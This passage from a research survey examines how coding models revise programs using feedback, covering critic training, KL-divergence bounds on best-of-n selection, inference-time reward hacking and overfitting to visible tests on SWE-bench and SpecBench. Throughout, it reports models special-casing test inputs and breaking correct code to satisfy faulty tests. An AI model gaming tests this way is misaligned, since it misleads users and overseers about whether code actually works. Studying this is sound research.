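| | Test details | −6.7 | −7.4 | −2.4 |
| | Trace | +0.6 | −1.6 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Verdict | −2.4 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| | Test details | −6.1 | −1.6 | −3.8 |
| | Trace | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.6 |

The details of a failed test did more harm than the verdict alone in almost every case, probably because they contain the wrong expected value. Traces did better than test details in 11 of 12 comparisons. But their gains over the first program were small (0.6 points on HumanEval+ is one problem), so their main advantage was breaking fewer correct programs.

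False alarms were rarer on hard problems because fewer of the first programs were correct. With GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, they made up 87% of reported failures on easy problems, 30% on medium ones and 6% on hard ones. The paper states that false alarms outnumber real failures on medium and hard problems, but its figure shows the reverse. With verdicts alone as feedback, GPT-4o gained almost 7 points on medium problems.

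Newer models still give misleading feedback on correct code. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 182 LiveCodeBench problems. A typical self-correction method gave such feedback in 113.2 cases on average, and the paper's method reduced this to 14.0. This method has the model write several simple, slow solutions to each problem and runs them on many random inputs. A statistical model then estimates from their agreements and disagreements which solution is most reliable, and that solution's outputs are used as the expected values. If the solutions share a mistake, their agreement can still be misleading.

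*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) used tests the model wrote to decide which repairs to keep. Of 291 repairs it kept, 11 made the program worse. One task was to list the contents of a directory, and a faulty test required the list to include the directory's own name. The model broke a correct program by adding a made-up entry to satisfy the test.

### Listing the valid alternatives

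Even a correct error message may be too vague to help. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested which parts of a message matter. They used 50 small text games in which the model submits a plan of up to four commands. The game runs the plan and rejects it at the first impossible command. In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open.

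The "structure" is a split of the feedback into three parts, which are the position of the bad command, the command itself, and up to 12 commands that would have been valid at that point. Ray and Goyal compared four kinds of feedback with the same games and models, and at most four attempts per game. These are the games won:

| Feedback after a rejected plan | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
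| Original error message | 14 | 8 |
| Position and bad command | 18 | 9 |
| Position, bad command and valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same three parts, as labeled data fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the list of valid commands. Putting the information in labeled fields instead of prose added at most one win, though the models needed somewhat fewer attempts. On a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four attempts to eight brought no extra wins when the models received the original, vague error message.

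It's unclear how much of this applies to programming. A list of 12 commands that includes a useful one nearly gives away the answer, and a test suite can rarely provide anything similar, though exceptions include the list of column names in the debug-gym example. A failed assertion usually gives only the right output for one input, so an agent can pass it by writing a special case for that input.

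Ray and Goyal also tried 15 HumanEval tasks with one visible test each. Every first program passed its visible test, so the loop never sent any feedback, but one of the programs failed the hidden tests.

### Training the critic and leaving the coder fixed

A critic can also learn which comments lead to working code. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method called CTRL to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B as a critic, while keeping the weights of the model that wrote the code fixed.

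The critic first learned to imitate critiques that a model had written with access to test results. It then trained by reinforcement learning, writing several critiques of the same program. The coding model revised the program once for each critique, and a critique earned a reward if its revision passed the tests. Training reinforced the critiques that earned more reward than others of the same program. After training, the critic worked without running any code.

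The table shows one round of revision on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, with the original Qwen2.5-Coder writing the code. All figures are percentages of problems:

| Feedback | Solved | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 7.9 | – | – |
| Raw test results | 9.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Own critique | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Own critique, written from test results | 11.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
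| GPT-4o's critique | 10.7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| CTRL critic after imitation only | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| CTRL critic after reinforcement learning | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

The trained critic's critiques worked as well as those based on real test results and better than those of GPT-4o, a stronger model. Most of the critic's improvement in telling right programs from wrong ones came from imitation, which raised its score from 61.2 to 68.6 out of 100, while reinforcement learning then raised it only to 69.1. But only reinforcement learning made the revisions better, so a critic needs to do more than judge programs accurately.

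Revised programs were also less similar to the originals when the trained critic wrote the critiques than when the model wrote its own (0.31 compared with 0.48). Good critiques may therefore reduce the anchoring that Verma observed. After five rounds, the coding model solved 16.2% of problems.

The critic also raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5% after five rounds. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o scored 33.4% after one round with the trained critic, below the 34.8% it reached with its own critiques. On MBPP+, the critic made almost no difference to GPT-4o's score.

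### Correct feedback that models fail to use

Accurate, detailed feedback doesn't guarantee a correct revision. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answers to math, science and general-knowledge questions, along with full solutions where available. GPT-4.1 mini then explained to other models what was wrong with their answers. The software hid the final answer if it appeared in the explanation, and each model could try each question up to ten times.

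Detailed explanations helped a lot. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3%, almost 27 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model leveled off below the score that Jiang and colleagues estimate it would have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best models fell 15 to 25 points short on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on graduate-level science questions.

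To find out why, the researchers had o4-mini classify the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved. It labeled 63% to 100% of these failures as cases where Claude did not use clear and correct feedback, depending on the dataset and on whether Claude used extended thinking. Most of the rest were cases of bad feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels on a sample. The 100% figure for AIME rests on very few problems, since that year's competition had only 30.

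Jiang and colleagues could not find out why models kept getting certain questions wrong. They could not predict these questions from the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps, and the questions differed between models. Raising the temperature with each attempt helped little. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried helped more but did not close the gap.

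These results seem to conflict with those of RefineBench, where several models passed over 95% of problems when told what was missing. The tasks may explain the difference, since adding a missing point to a legal essay is easier than redoing a calculation after being told which step was wrong. Programming includes both kinds of work, and neither study measured how often a coding agent ignores a correct critique.

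### Accuracy, specificity and independence

Feedback can be accurate, specific and independent of the model that wrote the program. Experiments have clearly isolated only specificity. Ray and Goyal added and removed the list of valid commands while keeping the rest of the loop the same, but they tested games rather than code. In programming, the evidence is the small difference between specific and generic comments in Self-Refine.

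Huang and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of how a critique's accuracy affects results, comparing loops with and without the correct answers. Their comparison shows that knowing when to stop helps, but not how a right or wrong explanation affects the outcome. Chen and colleagues show that wrong expected values do harm, but their traces differed from their test results in content as well as accuracy. A cleaner experiment would give a coding model right and wrong critiques of the same program, written in equal detail.

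The critic's independence from the writer is the hardest factor to separate from the others. Reflexion's false passes showed that a model can make the same mistake in its code and its tests. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes such a case, in which a model's test agreed with its own repair but not with the repair the developer intended. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots.

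That is plausible, but the different critics used in experiments are usually also more capable, so their critiques may just be more accurate. The CTRL critic, however, started as a copy of the coding model and still improved that model's programs, because its training had included test results that the coding model never saw. To isolate the effect of independence, researchers would need to compare two equally accurate and specific critics, only one of which makes the same kinds of mistakes as the coding model.

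## Theory: how hard revision and selection push on a flawed score

A critic checks only part of what the user wants, so an agent that optimizes the score hard enough may begin to exploit the critic's mistakes. Researchers can calculate how this happens for selection, because independent samples from one prompt follow simple laws of probability. No such laws describe revision, and most general claims about how it overfits are still conjectures.

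### Two rewards and a distance

Theory papers call the proxy score the proxy reward and true quality the true reward. For the `median` function, the true reward could be the share of all lists for which the program returns the right median. Nobody can measure that share exactly, but the theory only requires that it exist.

A third quantity describes how far a procedure has moved from what the model would write unaided. Let P(y) be the chance that the model writes program y from the original prompt, and Q(y) the chance that the whole procedure, including any selection or feedback, ends with y. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

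KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(y) × log(Q(y) / P(y))

Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how hard a procedure has pushed on a score. It is the average logarithm of how many times likelier the procedure has made each program it might end with, weighted by how often it ends with that program. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is 0 if the procedure changes nothing, and log 8, or 2.08 nats, if the procedure always ends with one program that the model writes an eighth of the time.

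### The limit on best-of-n

The number of draws limits how far selection can shift the distribution of programs. Best-of-n can return program y only if at least one of its n draws is y, and the chance of that is at most n × P(y), where P(y) is the chance of getting y in a single draw. Selection therefore can't make any program more than n times as likely, so the divergence from the original distribution can't exceed log n.

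A closer calculation lowers the limit. Rank all the programs that the model might write by their score, and let u be the position of the winner, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If no two draws ever tie, u has the probability density n × u^(n − 1), which is also the factor by which selection has raised the chance of a program at that position. The average logarithm of this factor is log n − (n − 1)/n. Ties and repeated programs can only reduce the divergence, so in general

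KL(best-of-n ‖ P) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 8, that is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.20 nats. For n = 1,000, it is still only 5.9.

Many papers had treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound and that the true value can be much lower. For example, if a model can give only two answers, each with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws.

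The bound is a theorem that holds for any model and any critic. It limits how far selection can move but doesn't guarantee that the selected program is good.

### How feedback gets past the limit

The proof holds only if every draw comes from the same prompt. But revision adds to the prompt after every failure, which can shift the probabilities by any amount.

In an invented example, a model that can't see the test adds a special case for lists of four in one of every 10,000 programs. After it reads "expected 2.5, got 3", it does so in one of five. Best-of-8 would return such a program at most 0.08% of the time, while a single revision would do so 20% of the time. That difference alone puts the distribution of revised programs at least 1.34 nats from the distribution under the original prompt, which is more than best-of-8 can reach.

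The number of revisions alone can't bound the divergence, because another model could always respond more strongly to the feedback. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same point about editing a prompt that a system reuses, and the notes in a reflection memory are text of this kind. Limiting the prompt's length leaves finitely many possible prompts but gives no useful bound on how much they change the model's behavior, because a short instruction can change it completely and a long one may do almost nothing.

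How far real coding agents move with each revision is an empirical question. Feedback is useful partly because it can take the model a long way. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyze a puzzle whose solution has L steps, with S options at each step. They bound a measure of how hard the puzzle is to learn for different kinds of feedback:

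| Feedback on a wrong solution | Difficulty grows at most like | With 10 options and 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | S^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |

An agent with good feedback can therefore find a solution that sampling without feedback would almost never produce. The theorem assumes that the feedback isn't systematically misleading and that the agent can interpret it. Self-written tests with wrong expected values break the first assumption, and a model that ignores a correct critique breaks the second.

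The theorem also applies only to the goal that the feedback describes. A failed assertion plausibly speeds up the search for any program that passes the test, including one that special-cases the test, but no theorem gives the share of passing programs that do this.

Divergence in this sense depends little on how much the code changes. Verma's small models often returned a near-copy of the failed program in their context. A model given only the original prompt would seldom write that program again, so the probabilities behind these retries had probably moved far from the original ones, even though the code hardly changed.

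### When a few draws help and many hurt

Wahi works through an example small enough to calculate exactly. It has five possible outputs, which could stand for five programs:

| Program | Chance in one draw | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

This critic, which Wahi calls proxy A, ranks the first three programs correctly. Its serious mistakes are on d and e, which score highest but are rare. Program e might special-case the tests.

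Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring program among its draws. To find the chance that this is c, take the chance that all n draws are c or worse and subtract the chance that all are b or worse. For n = 8, that is 0.96⁸ − 0.8⁸, or about 0.55. The same calculation for the other programs gives the averages:

| Draws | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL divergence (nats) | Upper bound (nats) |
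|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 2.95 | 3.17 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 5.25 | 5.93 |

Eight draws usually include at least one c, but include e only 4% of the time. With 1,024 draws, e appears 99% of the time and is selected whenever it appears. The critic makes the same error on e in both cases, but the error hardly matters with eight draws because e is so rarely among them.

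Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) formally define this pattern in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their definition applies to methods with a setting, such as the number of draws, that raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence as it increases. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if, beyond some value of the setting, the average true reward is lower than it was at that value, even though the proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. They call the best value the hacking threshold, which is eight draws in Wahi's example.

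Reward hacking is one of four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues describe. True reward can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Their main theorem states that the curve for methods such as best-of-n can have at most one turning point, whatever the true reward is, but this is too general. Suppose the only correct programs are between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the critic's ranking and between the 99th and 99.5th. Best-of-n is then right 10.5% of the time with one draw, 12.0% with two, 5.1% with eight and 25.1% with 138, after which accuracy falls toward zero. For best-of-n, the claim holds if true reward has at most one turning point along the critic's ranking, as in Wahi's example.

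If quality has a single peak, an engineer can find the threshold by raising the number of draws until quality on held-out tests starts to fall. If there are several peaks, the first fall may come before the highest one. In both cases, the engineer needs a measure of true quality to detect the fall.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer selection method, which usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the highest. They took 60,000 answers from a small language model and made the proxy wrong about only the top 5% of its ranking. From about 50 draws upward, the softer method at its best setting achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. The answers were ordinary text, so any benefit for code is conjecture.

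### Measurements with learned critics

The main early measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used GPT-3 models, now very old, and general instructions rather than programming tasks. A reward model is a neural network that scores answers, usually after training on human preferences. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized answers against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

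As the small models' scores rose, the large model's score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, its score under best-of-n fitted the curve

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here, α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and both depend on the critic. The curve peaks at d = α / (2β). Gao and colleagues fitted the curve with up to 1,000 draws, and it still held in a test with 60,000, but it is a summary of their data and not a theorem.

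They also optimized the answers by reinforcement learning, which trains the model's weights. Divergence from the original model grows only like log n in best-of-n, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning, where each step starts from the result of the last. The experiment gives no evidence about how fast divergence grows in a revision loop. It might also grow quickly, since each revision builds on the last, although the weights stay fixed.

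Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also more to make them worse. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the large model's score against the small model's. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimized.

A more recent theorem describes how much optimization a learned critic can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider a critic that learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. They assume that true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and that a fraction f of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With a divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

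σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2fM)))

Once K reaches the second term, increasing it further can't raise this ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons move that point by only about 2.3 nats. In experiments with critics trained on up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

A suite of three tests also contains very little information about what the user wants, so by analogy it should support only a little optimization before the gains run out. But the theorem doesn't show how many revisions a test suite can support, because tests aren't pairwise comparisons and a few well-chosen ones can rule out most wrong programs.

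### Moving farther without exploiting more

It is tempting to conclude that revision must overfit more than selection because it can move farther from the starting model. Wahi gives a counterexample with three outputs, each equally likely at first. All have a true reward of 0, but the critic mistakenly gives the second a score of 1. Two procedures change the chances as follows:

| | First | Second | Third | KL divergence | Average proxy reward |
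|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Procedure A | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Procedure B | 33% | 40% | 27% | 0.013 | 0.40 |

Procedure B exploits the critic's mistake more, even though it hardly moves. Procedure A moves about 20 times as far, but away from the output that the critic overrates. The true reward is 0 throughout, so this example is about the gap between the two rewards, not a fall in quality.

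Under proxy B, Wahi's second critic for the five programs, quality collapses at a small divergence. Proxy B gives its highest score, 0.90, to program a, which is useless and makes up half of all draws. Best-of-8 therefore lowers the average true reward from 0.31 to about 0.003, with a divergence of 0.67 nats. Under proxy A, best-of-8 more than doubles the true reward, even though the divergence is larger, at 1.11 nats. The effect on true reward depends on whether selection favors programs that the critic overrates.

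Distance can still limit the harm. Let M be the difference between the critic's largest overestimate and its largest underestimate. Wahi shows that the average gap between proxy and true reward can change by at most

M × √(KL / 2)

This theorem gives a loose bound. Under proxy A, where M is 1, the formula allows the gap to change by up to 0.75 for best-of-8, but the actual change is about 0.10.

With this formula, the number of draws is enough to calculate a limit for selection. Revision requires measuring the divergence, and many companies that host models don't provide the probabilities needed. Capping the number of edits can't replace that measurement, because one edit can add the special case. Wahi also reports a production case in which prompt edits raised the judge's scores without improving the work.

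### Passing is not the same as being correct

Test suites are often simpler than these critics, because a program either passes or fails. For one task, let p now be the chance that a draw is correct, and q the chance that it is wrong but passes anyway. Assume every correct program passes. A draw then fails with probability 1 − p − q.

Suppose the agent keeps resampling until a program passes. To get its first pass on try k, it must fail k − 1 times. The chance of finishing on that try with a correct program is (1 − p − q)^(k − 1) × p, and the chance of finishing with any passing program is (1 − p − q)^(k − 1) × (p + q). The first factor cancels, so

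chance that a passing program is correct = p / (p + q)

The chance that a passing program is correct doesn't depend on the number of tries, because each draw is independent of the earlier failures. If p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, that chance is 75% whether the program passed on the first try or the fiftieth.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a more general formula that also allows for correct programs failing the tests. In the simpler case here, the chance of having a correct program after at most N tries is

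p / (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N)

With the same p and q, the chance of ending with a correct program is 69% after five tries and approaches 75% with more. More tries on a single task never reduce it. This differs from Wahi's example because a pass/fail test can't score a special-cased program above a correct one.

Resampling can still move the distribution of programs far from the original, even though the ratio of correct programs to false passes stays the same. Beirami and colleagues show that resampling until a program passes gives a KL divergence of log(1 / (p + q)). That is 0.92 nats in this example, and it would be 6.9 nats if only one draw in 1,000 passed.

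Revision can change that balance. After each failure, the new context replaces p and q with new values, p₂ and q₂ for the second version, p₃ and q₃ for the third, and so on. If the second version passes, it is correct with probability p₂ / (p₂ + q₂), which can be higher or lower than before. The next table allows two versions and starts each time from p = 0.3 and q = 0.1. The values for the second version are invented:

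| Second version | p₂ | q₂ | Passed within two tries | Correct within two tries | Correct, among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 0.30 | 0.10 | 64% | 48% | 75% |
| Revised after feedback that explains the fault | 0.50 | 0.05 | 73% | 60% | 82% |
| Revised after feedback that invites a special case | 0.20 | 0.50 | 82% | 42% | 51% |

The last loop produces the fewest correct programs, but a study that scored all three loops with the visible tests would rank it first because it has the highest pass rate. The formulas are exact for any input values, but they can't show which kind of feedback a real error message resembles. Experiments have to estimate p₂ and q₂, which requires held-out tests as well as visible ones.

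### Why late passes are less trustworthy

So far, p and q have described a single task. A benchmark contains many tasks, and the agent solves most of the easy ones early. Those left after several failed tries are mainly hard, and a pass on a hard task is more likely to be false. The share of correct programs among new passes can therefore fall with each try, even if the agent never sees an error message.

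*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes this with a simple model that has two kinds of task, with values set from results for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama gets them right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time. A wrong program passes the tests 25% of the time for both kinds of task.

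For an easy task, p is 0.87 and q is 0.13 × 0.25, or about 0.03, so 96% of passing programs are correct. For a hard task, p is 0.13 and q is 0.87 × 0.25, or about 0.22, and only 37% are correct. Resampling doesn't change either figure, but it does change the mix of unsolved tasks:

| Try | Hard tasks, among those still unsolved | Correct, among programs that pass on this try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
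| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 38% |

Whether another try is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false pass does. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should continue only while more than half of new passes are correct. In this model, it should stop after two tries, even if computation is free. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm, more than 91% of passes must be correct, and even the first try isn't worth making.

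Stroebl and colleagues found the same tendency in real programs. They drew 200 samples per task, using the original HumanEval tests to decide when to stop and the much larger HumanEval+ set to judge the result. False passes became more common in later tries. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models tested. False passes rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and gradually for some other models, and the researchers don't know why.

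One false pass came from a task to return only the positive numbers in a list. The program also converted each number to an integer, which would turn 2.5 into 2. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. The model made this mistake without having been given a failure message to fit its code to.

Such mistakes limit how much resampling can improve accuracy. If a strong model's first program is correct more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model can't match it by drawing more samples. Stroebl and colleagues found that several weaker models could never match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o sample on HumanEval+, even with unlimited samples. These models are now old, but the same argument applies to newer ones.

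More recently, Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models pass weak tests more often, with rates on HumanEval ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. But a stronger model's passing programs can still be correct more often, because it writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is correct 10% of the time on some task and the strong one 85%. With those false-pass rates, q is about 0.014 for the weak model and 0.047 for the strong one, and their passing programs are correct 88% and 95% of the time, respectively.

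The same arithmetic matters when interpreting experiments on revision. If code that passes the visible tests on later tries fails held-out tests more often, the agent may be fitting its code to the visible tests, or only the hard tasks may be left. To separate the two, researchers need to resample on the same tasks and compare revised and resampled passes from the same try. In the two-type model, a loop whose third-try passes were correct 40% of the time would look badly overfitted next to the 84% on the first try, even though plain resampling would have reached only 42% on the third.

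## Held-out tests: does revised code pass what the agent never saw?

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used held-out tests to study overfitting in repair tools, which at the time tried variants of a faulty program until one passed its tests. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in that study, more thorough visible tests led to better held-out results, and novice programmers' patches also overfit. With language models, it is hard to tell how much of a held-out failure comes from revising the code and how much from the difficulty of the task.

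### Revising until a generated test passes

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) studied 449 issues (reported faults or requested features) from SWE-bench Verified. An open issue rarely comes with a test, so many agents write their own. For each issue, an existing system, Agentless, wrote a patch, and another, e-Otter++, wrote a test that should fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Both systems used the same model, either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, which are now old.

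If the patch passed the generated test, the process ended there. Otherwise a revision loop began. The model read the test, the changed functions and the output of both runs, decided whether the code or the test was at fault, and rewrote that part. If the new pair of patch and test still didn't work, it replaced the old pair only if it had a higher score:

score = (F + P + C) / 3

F is 1 if the test fails on the old code, P is 1 if it passes on the new code, and C is the share of added and deleted lines that the test runs. The loop stopped at the first success or after 15 rounds.

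The held-out tests were the official ones that the project's developers wrote when they fixed the issue, together with older tests of features that should still work. The table counts patches that passed the generated test:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed | Of these, failed held-out tests | GPT-4o, passed | Of these, failed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
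| Only after revision | 22 | 14 (63.6%) | 22 | 13 (59.1%) |

With Claude, the loop ran on the 220 issues whose first patch had failed the generated test. Of the 22 patches that then passed that test, eight also passed the held-out tests, but one of those eight issues had already been solved before the loop began. Two other issues went from solved to unsolved, so the net gain was five issues.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the problem with an issue from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Django's admin pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, `{'foo': 'bar'}`, when they should have used JSON's double quotes, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The generated test checked exactly this example, and the first patch failed it. The revised patch passed:

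```python
elif isinstance(field, JSONField):
    try:
        return json.dumps(value)
    except (TypeError, ValueError):
        return empty_value_display
```

The official test has four other values. This code displays three of them correctly (a nested dictionary, a list and a string). The fourth is `{('a', 'b'): 'c'}`, whose key is a pair of strings. JSON can't express such a key, so `json.dumps` raises an error and the patch displays the placeholder for an empty field. The developers wanted Django to fall back on Python's notation.

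This is a mild case, because the issue doesn't mention values that JSON can't express, and the revised patch handles the reported example, which the first patch didn't. The revised patch is probably better, even though the benchmark still counts the issue as unsolved. Ahmed and colleagues apply the term "test overfitting" to any patch that passes the generated test and fails a held-out one, whether or not revision made the code worse.

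The generated test may also be at fault. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) points out that a test can fail on the old code, pass on the new code and still accept many wrong fixes. One way to detect a lax test is to make slightly altered copies of a fix and count how many the test accepts but a stricter test rejects.

### Hiding the generated test and revealing the official one

An agent can't write a special case for an expected value it hasn't seen. Ahmed and colleagues therefore repeated the loop and told the model only whether its patch had passed. In one version the model still received other hints, such as the suspected faulty line. In another it received neither the test nor the hints.

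With the hints, 18 of Claude's patches passed, but 13 of those failed the held-out tests. Without the hints, 14 passed and 8 of those failed. For GPT-4o, 12 of 17 passing patches failed with the hints and 11 of 16 failed without them. Hiding the test lowered the number of passing patches but had no clear effect on the share that failed the held-out tests, which stayed between 57% and 72%. If copying expected values had been the main cause of the false passes, that share should have dropped.

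Ahmed and colleagues also put the official tests in the loop, which left only the older tests held out. Among patches that passed the official tests, 5.8% of Claude's (13 of 223) and 11.3% of GPT-4o's (22 of 194) broke something that had worked before. Claude solved 243 of the 449 issues, up from 229, a gain of about 3 percentage points. (The paper doesn't explain how 243 issues can be solved when its table lists only 223 passing patches.) Since even the official tests brought such a small gain, poor tests can't have been the main obstacle. On most of the remaining issues, the model couldn't write a working patch.

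### Harder issues or worse revisions?

The 22% and 64% rates come from different issues, so the increase doesn't measure the damage done by revision. A patch entered the loop only if its first version had failed, so the loop received the harder issues and the ones with bad tests.

The paper's numbers show that the groups differed before any revision. Claude's first patch passed the generated test on 229 issues, and 179 of those patches (78%) were right. Coincidentally, 229 first patches were also right in total, which leaves about 50 right patches among the 220 that failed the test, or about 23%. After revision, 36% of the patches that passed the test in this harder group were right. That is far below 78%, but it gives no sign that revision made the code worse.

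Resampling could have produced a similar drop, since the tasks still unsolved after each try are harder, as in the two-type model of Stroebl and colleagues. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this by resampling on the same 220 issues, so their experiment shows that a late pass deserves less trust, but not whether revision caused the drop.

Three of the 22 patches changed only the test, so they can't have been fitted to it. The sample is also small, and with 14 failures out of 22, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%.

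How large the problem looks also depends on the denominator, as Wu and colleagues stress in their audit of 33 studies. The 14 false passes are 64% of the revised patches that passed but 3% of all issues.

*FeatureArc* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that add features to a program in stages and write their own tests. When the last self-written test passed, the hidden tests for the new feature also passed 52.7% of the time. After a failed stage, this rate dropped to 24.5%. Here too, the effect of difficulty can't be separated from that of earlier mistakes, because an agent that fails one stage builds the next on faulty code. In 236 of 1,304 failed stages, the hidden tests didn't compile, mostly because the agent had chosen different names or types than the tests expected, so these failures don't necessarily mean the program behaved wrongly.

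### SpecBench: testing features alone and together

The generated tests in Ahmed and colleagues' study could be wrong. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses visible tests that are correct but narrow. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a whole system from a written specification. The reference solutions range from a 1,500-line JSON parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel.

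The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check separately whether a query can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test does all of this in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference solutions pass both sets. The measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

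gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and held-out pass rates grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, though (R² = 0.21).

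Part of this trend may come from the test suites. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, and the long ones average 54 tests for 45,600 lines. That is about ten tests per thousand lines for the short tasks and just over one for the long ones, so the agents building large systems had much less feedback on each part of their code.

### Three outer loops

Zhao and colleagues ran coding agents inside three outer loops, the procedures that select which version of the program the agent works on next. Their experiment comes closest to directly comparing revision with selection pressure on long tasks.

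Linear only revises existing code. Each step continues from the latest version, and the loop returns the final one. Autoresearch also follows a single chain but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE searches a tree of versions. At each step it can write a new draft, repair a broken version or improve a promising one, and it favors the version with the highest visible score.

If choosing by the visible score caused the gap, Linear should have the smallest gap and the other two larger ones. The results don't follow that order:

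| Agent | Result under the three loops |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three |
| Codex (GPT-5.2-Codex) | Largest gap under Autoresearch, best held-out score under AIDE |
| OpenCode (various models) | Largest gap under AIDE, better held-out scores under Autoresearch and Linear |

Keeping the version with the best visible score seems to have hurt Codex in one loop and helped it in another. For Claude Code, the outer loop hardly mattered. One likely reason is that each step is a whole agent session with terminal access, so the agent revises a lot within each step whatever the outer loop. Another is that visible scores were close to 100%, which left little difference between versions to select on. None of the loops is pure resampling, so the comparison can't show what independent attempts would have scored.

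More steps did not close the gap. The typical gap grew late in the search under AIDE and Linear, and stayed flatter but above zero under Autoresearch. Since Linear doesn't select by score between steps, its growing gap suggests that revision alone can widen the gap.

A program can improve even as its gap widens. Suppose it goes from passing 50% of visible tests and 45% of held-out ones to passing 100% and 75%. Its gap grows from 5 points to 25, but its held-out score rises by 30 points. A program that passes no tests has a gap of zero, as some of the broken compilers in the benchmark did. Zhao and colleagues plot the gap at each step but not the held-out score, so their curves don't show whether the held-out score fell, stayed the same or rose more slowly than the visible score.

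### The lookup-table compiler

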